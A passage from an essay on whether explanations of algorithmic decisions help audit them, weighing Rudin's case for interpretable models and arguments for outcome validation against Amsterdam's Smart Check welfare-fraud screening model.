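In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation calculated afterwards can't match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and nobody can be sure which. Rudin also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate on structured data, and suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well.

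Smart Check used a readable model, as Rudin advises, and still failed. This doesn't refute Rudin, who never claimed that a readable model must be fair. The Amsterdam auditors could at least trust that the model's contributions were exact, whereas in FinRegLab's tests of credit models, different SHAP tools gave different reasons for the same applicant. But the faults lay in the training labels, the threshold and the difference between past and live applicants. The contributions would have been just as exact without these faults, so their exactness was little help in judging whether the system was faulty.

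The equal-performance condition has also become harder to meet since 2019, because the newest foundation models outperform explainable boosting machines on tabular data, and requiring exact contributions can reduce accuracy even more on text. Where the gap is large, Rudin's rule would permit the opaque model, and an auditor would need another way to check it.

### The case for validation

In their 2021 paper *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that doctors can't use current explanation methods to decide whether to trust a model's prediction for an individual patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung X-ray, but it doesn't show whether the model reacted to a sign of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place, and doctors tend to assume it was pneumonia. Medicine already relies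 on drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. The researchers therefore recommend thorough validation, including tests at hospitals other than the one that supplied the data, and warn against making explanations a condition for clinical use.

Almost everything that went wrong in Amsterdam supports doubts that explanations reveal a faulty system, since outcome tests, not the explanations, found the faults. The experiments in which explanations raised confidence without improving decisions also support those doubts.

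Yet validation on past applications, which was enough to reject the first model, also misled the city for a time. After reweighting, Smart Check passed its fairness test and appeared to beat the caseworkers, but within months the pilot on live applications contradicted both results.

Welfare also lacks the kind of outcome that drug trials can usually count on, such as a patient's recovery, which doesn't depend on what the doctor expected. The factory that needs 299 defective vials can likewise be fairly sure that they are defective. In Amsterdam, however, the "correct" answer was an investigator's opinion that an application deserved scrutiny, so a model could score well by reproducing the investigators' prejudices, no matter how many cases it was tested on.

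### Explanations as grounds for a challenge

Many researchers and regulators take a position between these two. They hold that people need an explanation to challenge a score, but that an explanation is not enough to show that the system is sound. The second claim is well supported. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), which examines software that flags employees as security risks, sets out what an auditor may conclude from an alert's explanation. The ranking of features depended on which other employees the researchers used for comparison, so it can't by itself prove discrimination against a group. Some employees' cases could not be given a properly checked explanation, and the paper recommends reporting whose cases these were. It adds that nobody has yet tested whether its recommendations lead to better decisions.

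The first half is true of only some challenges. Suppose Smart Check flags an applicant because the city has four addresses on file for her, but she has lived at only two. She can correct the mistake only if someone tells her that the number of addresses affected the result and how many the city recorded. A table of error rates for women or Dutch nationals would not help her. SCHUFA's published points also show people which entry is worth disputing.

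A challenge on behalf of a group doesn't need an explanation. ProPublica made its case against COMPAS without the formula, and the evidence against Smart Check's treatment of parents came from counts of right and wrong flags.

Explaining every score perfectly and equalising every error rate would still not answer an objection to screening people by algorithm at all. Amsterdam presented its plans to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's criticism persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that using an algorithm to check every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.
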